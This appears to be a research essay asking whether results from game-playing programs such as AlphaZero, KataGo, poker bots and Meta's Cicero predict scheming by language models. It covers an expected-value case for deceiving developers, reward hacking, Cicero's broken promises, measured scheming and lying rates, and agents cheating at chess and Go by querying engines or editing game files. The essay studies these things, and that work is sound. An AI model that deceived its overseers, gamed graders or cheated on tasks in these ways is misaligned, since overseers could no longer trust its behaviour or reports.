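An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply with its developers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that performs well in training because it expects this to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He estimated that ordinary training would have about a 25 per cent chance of producing a schemer if the model was somewhat more capable than humans, pursued goals and understood its own situation.

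AlphaZero can't scheme, because it has no way to learn from its training that it has developers. Its results bear on strategic deception by language models only through an inference about how a model would respond to an opportunity that never came up in training.

### From unfamiliar positions to unfamiliar opportunities

Suppose a model would gain G by deceiving its developers, would lose L if they caught it, and has a probability p of getting away with it. Compared with complying, the expected value of deceiving them is

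pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p is above L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, deception pays only when the chance of success is above 90 per cent. A model that compares outcomes when it makes a decision would comply at 80 per cent and deceive at 95, even if nothing like the second situation had occurred in training. A model that acts on trained habits makes no such comparison. If honesty always earned the most reward in training, it would probably stay honest.

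Results from games suggest that trained habits lead to the choice with the best expected value only in situations close to the training data, while explicit planning can also find that choice in unfamiliar ones. If the same is true of language models, a model might miss a novel chance to scheme when it doesn't deliberate but take it when it does.

But a habit still determines what a program does when it no longer picks the best option. KataGo's policy passed and lost against the passing trick, and a language model's habits could also do harm in an unfamiliar situation. If training rewarded a model for hiding its failures, hiding them could become a habit. The inference therefore applies only to deception that a model has to work out for itself.

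*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work. The model may have learned one narrow trick, such as always skipping a computer program's difficult tests, or it may reason about what its grader rewards, which should help it find new tricks in new tasks.

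Carlsmith treats habit and explicit reasoning as two ends of a range, with humans somewhere in the middle. He expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and a limited set of tasks that demand speed to favour habits. A bond trader with good instincts can beat one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts would fail in another market. He also suspects that scheming takes more explicit reasoning than being a helpful assistant. A schemer behaves well only because it calculates that doing so serves its goals, and it has to be ready to stop when that changes.

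### The case for using evidence from games

Games are among the few settings where researchers can measure how good a choice was. In Nim they know the right move in every position, and in chess and Go they can test the same network with and without search. With a language model, they seldom know which choice would have served its aims best, or whether it has stable aims.

Explicit planners also find moves that training never rewarded. In the altered mazes, the modified search found the new route even though the network still favoured the old one. A language model that plans well might find a new way to deceive someone without having been rewarded for it.

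In an online debate, one participant argued that a planning system searches only as far as it needs to perform well, so it would not move arbitrarily far from its habits. Another replied that more capable systems can plan further and so depart further from their habits, and that a highly capable model would plan its deceptions too. The second participant argued that scheming is one use of a general ability to model other people and plan around them, which a model also needs to manage staff or play poker, and that learning a separate reflex for each person it might deceive would waste parameters and training examples.

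Go gives some reason to doubt the argument from efficiency. KataGo learned to handle rings shape by shape, although one rule for counting liberties would cover them all. So training doesn't always find the general method, even when it would be more efficient. But language models get far more varied practice in predicting people than KataGo got with rings, so the argument may still hold for them.

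*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three abilities that strategic deception requires: awareness of one's own situation, goal-directed behaviour, and an understanding of what other people believe. Of these, AlphaZero has at most goal-directed behaviour. Its results can therefore show how well planning carries over to new positions, but not whether a language model has the other two abilities.

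### How language models differ from game programs

Programmers give AlphaZero its objective, so it uses any extra search to try to win. Nobody specifies a language model's aims so exactly, and its developers can't be sure which aims training has produced. Deliberation leads to scheming only if the model has an aim that scheming would serve, which weakens the inference from board games. A model that had learned to value honesty could use deliberation to stay honest in an unfamiliar situation. Carlsmith adds that a model's aims may be hard to separate from its skills and habits, in which case training couldn't simply replace one goal with another and leave the planning intact.

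AlphaZero's search can compute exactly what position follows each move. A model planning to deceive someone has to guess what that person will notice and believe, and the errors accumulate over a long plan. Games therefore make planned deception look more likely to succeed than it would be. They don't necessarily exaggerate how often a model would try it, since a model with a poor picture of the world may also overestimate its chances. But the open world offers more options than AlphaZero's list of legal moves, because an agent with access to a computer can look for ways to win that nobody listed.

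An adversary trained to find weaknesses discovered the cyclic attack, whereas opportunities to deceive usually arise without anyone designing them to make trained habits fail. Generalizing from the attack would therefore exaggerate how easily trained honesty would break down in ordinary new situations. The chess transformers that solved puzzles with extra promoted pieces almost as well as normal puzzles are better evidence about such situations.

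However, a model that does plan to deceive could take the adversary's role, and its developers' monitoring would be the victim. The Go results are more worrying in that case, because a novice-level player beat a superhuman one by finding a single blind spot. But a language model could rarely practise against the people monitoring it as freely as the adversary practised against KataGo.

AlphaZero learned each game separately from self-play, whereas language models train on a wide range of human writing, including many accounts of lies and betrayals. Fewer situations are really new to them, and they could deceive someone by imitating what they have read. A lack of deliberation is therefore less reassuring in a language model than in a game program. By Carlsmith's reasoning, broad training also favours explicit planning. His contrasting example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer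 game StarCraft, which adapts well enough to win but would need to be much more goal-directed to scheme.

Finally, both players in chess and Go see the whole board, so the cyclic adversary sets its trap in full view. These games therefore provide no evidence about whether planning leads to concealment, and the comparison with language models needs games with hidden cards or hidden intentions.

### Bluffing in poker

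A poker program can learn to bluff just by trying to win as much as possible. Suppose a player bets an amount B when the pot is P and holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins P + B with probability q and otherwise loses B. Calling breaks even when

q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, so q = B/(P + 2B).

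When the bet equals the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time and the strong hands earn less. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent profits by calling.

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) studies two programs in a simplified version of poker. DQN learns the value of each action by trial and error, while CFR calculates a strategy by repeatedly adjusting it toward actions that would have done better. The paper describes bluffing by such programs as a by-product of optimal play. Both methods do most of their computation before the game, so a program can bluff from a stored strategy without searching during play. Such bluffing is an exception to the claim that deception always requires decision-time search, although the programs were trained on the same game in which they bluff.

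Language models are much weaker at poker. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that they lose to traditional algorithms, rely on rules of thumb, and sometimes act against their own written reasoning. In a pilot study for *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), researchers trained a model on discussions from a poker forum. The model explained hands more fluently but still had a shallow grasp of many poker concepts. The researchers instead trained their main system to match strategies calculated by a poker solver.

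A language model's bluff is also hard to identify. As *Poker Arena* (2026) points out, we can't tell from the bets alone whether a player bluffed deliberately or overplayed a weak hand. Its scoring system therefore has another model read the player's reasoning to check whether the player had identified the hand as weak. This works only if the reasoning reflects what produced the bet, which is doubtful for models whose actions contradict their reasoning.

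### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they hide their intentions. Cicero, a program that Meta announced in 2022, combined a strategic planner with a language model that wrote its messages. The developers trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Courthouse News reports that they described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". According to the forum post *We need to talk about Cicero*, one developer also implied that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

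*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, gives counterexamples from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero made a commitment that they say it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked a player after agreeing not to. In a third, it explained a ten-minute outage with a story about a girlfriend.

These cases probably have different causes. Cicero matches its messages to its current plan but isn't bound by old promises, so a message can fit the plan when Cicero sends it and become false when the planner later finds a better move. The excuse about a girlfriend served no plan in the game and looks like an imitation of human players' messages. The commitment that Cicero supposedly never meant to keep is the best evidence of planned deception, but a few selected messages can't show how common such deception was.

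*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) asked human players to mark messages they thought were lies. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 per cent of other people's. But they were poor judges, since only five of the 162 human messages they marked were deliberate lies according to the senders. The higher figure for Cicero therefore shows that people distrusted it, but is weak evidence of how often it lied.

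People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They told Cicero 273 deliberate lies and each other 45, which the paper reports as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent of all 7,395 messages that people sent. But only 2,276 of those messages went to other people and the rest went to Cicero, so people lied in about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of their messages to each other. They therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often, whereas comparing the published percentages would give a ratio of about six.

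### Language models with and without written reasoning

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that language models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. They gave several models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, and varied how disadvantageous it was to be honest. When the models had to answer immediately, they preferred the honest option about 80 per cent of the time. These results count against the idea that deliberation encourages deception, but they are weak evidence about scheming because the models were only choosing between options in a described situation and had nothing to gain from deception.

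Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the reasoning explain the change. They had another model read the reasoning with the decision removed and predict the final answer. It was right for about 97 per cent of the honest answers and 53 per cent of the deceptive ones. They call the second figure no better than chance, but that understates how informative the predictions were. Half the answers in the sample were deceptive, so by these figures a prediction of deception was right about 95 per cent of the time. The reasoning does contain signs of deception, although the second model recognized none in nearly half the deceptive cases.

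Another proposed explanation is that deceptive answers are unstable. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the network's activations reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Some of this difference would appear anyway. For example, if a new answer had an 80 per cent chance of being honest regardless of the first answer, deceptive answers would flip four times as often as honest ones. Whether or not deceptive answers are unstable, reasoning mostly returned the models to their usual answer, whereas search in a game program can find a good move that the policy had neglected.

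*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested scheming more directly by placing five older models in 400 simulated jobs. When the instructions included no long-term goal and no pressure, the models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs. When the instructions added a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, the reported rates rose to 74 to 81 per cent. Adding a goal is much like giving a game program its objective, so the result shows how readily these models act covertly for a goal they are given, but not how often they would develop one of their own.

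The rates are also too high to describe ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. Compared with human judgments, their automatic monitor had an accuracy and a precision of 83.03 per cent each and caught every case of scheming. All three figures are possible only if the monitor labelled every run in the comparison as scheming. About one label in six was therefore wrong, and the comparison doesn't show that the monitor can recognize a run without scheming.

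In some runs the models acted covertly without mentioning it in their reasoning. They may have acted from habit, or planned inside the network without writing the plan down. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) defines strategic deception partly by reasoning steps that justify it, which makes deception easier to measure but excludes cases like these.

Højmark and colleagues avoided relying on written reasoning by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred some feature f of the model's answers and another authority, such as the developer, opposed it. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies produced f is the "grader gap":

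rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the other authority wants it.

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores both scores zero. In tests of coding style on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, this score tended to rise as training went on. In one test of honesty, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but couldn't finish its task without it. The late version's willingness to keep the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, much more than the early version's did.

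This is close to the change in behaviour predicted by the inference from games, because the documents altered the model's beliefs without rewarding it for either choice. But it doesn't prove that the model deliberates. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and can adjust its move to them in one pass, and a language model could have learned to respond to a grader's wishes in the same way. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results may not apply to released models.

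Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make deception more effective. In the bidding games in *Evolving Deception* (2026), reasoning models told more elaborate lies but won only 12 to 20 per cent of the time. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what language-model agents announced with what they did on the next turn of a strategy game. The two differed 44 per cent of the time when the agents had no permission to lie and 65 per cent when they did. The paper counts every mismatch as a lie, although some agents may have changed their plans after announcing them, as Cicero's planner could.

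### Winning at chess and Go outside the rules

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built chess and Go tasks that an agent can win by cheating. The agent starts from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo. The instructions describe the game as a tournament to evaluate the agent's playing ability and present the opponent as another model's agent, but don't explicitly forbid engine help. While exploring the files, the agent can discover a way to ask its opponent's engine for moves. Phan and colleagues count it as cheating if the agent tries to get engine help or edits the game files, whether or not the attempt works.

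| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Unlike AlphaZero, an agent with access to files can try to win by using the computer running the game as well as by choosing moves. We can't tell from these rates whether an agent worked out the shortcut or had learned in training that looking for answers in nearby files often works. DeepSeek's agent never cheated in the board games but cheated in most of the other tasks, so an agent's record in one setting is a poor guide to its record in another.

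Phan and colleagues also repeated another group's chess test after changing one sentence of the instructions. The original sentence asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. The new one asked them to show their ability against other players. Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Fable's from 30 to zero, in 20 games for each agent and wording. The engine was just as available and useful under the new wording. An agent that cared only about winning would have used it under both wordings, so the agents' view of what the task allowed must also have mattered.

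Cheating of this kind is not necessarily scheming, because an agent counts as cheating even if it admits to using the engine, and winning one game needs no long-term aim. A schemer that suspected it was being tested would have reason to behave well, but agents that voiced this suspicion cheated in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 62.3 per cent for the rest. The comparison gives no sign of strategic restraint, although it doesn't separate the effect of suspicion from differences between models and tasks.

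Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests, which gave no warning of the severe misalignment that its models later showed in real cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour that the earlier ones missed, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved using only the permitted targets. The case studies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) include code sabotage and false labelling by frontier models acting as autonomous agents.
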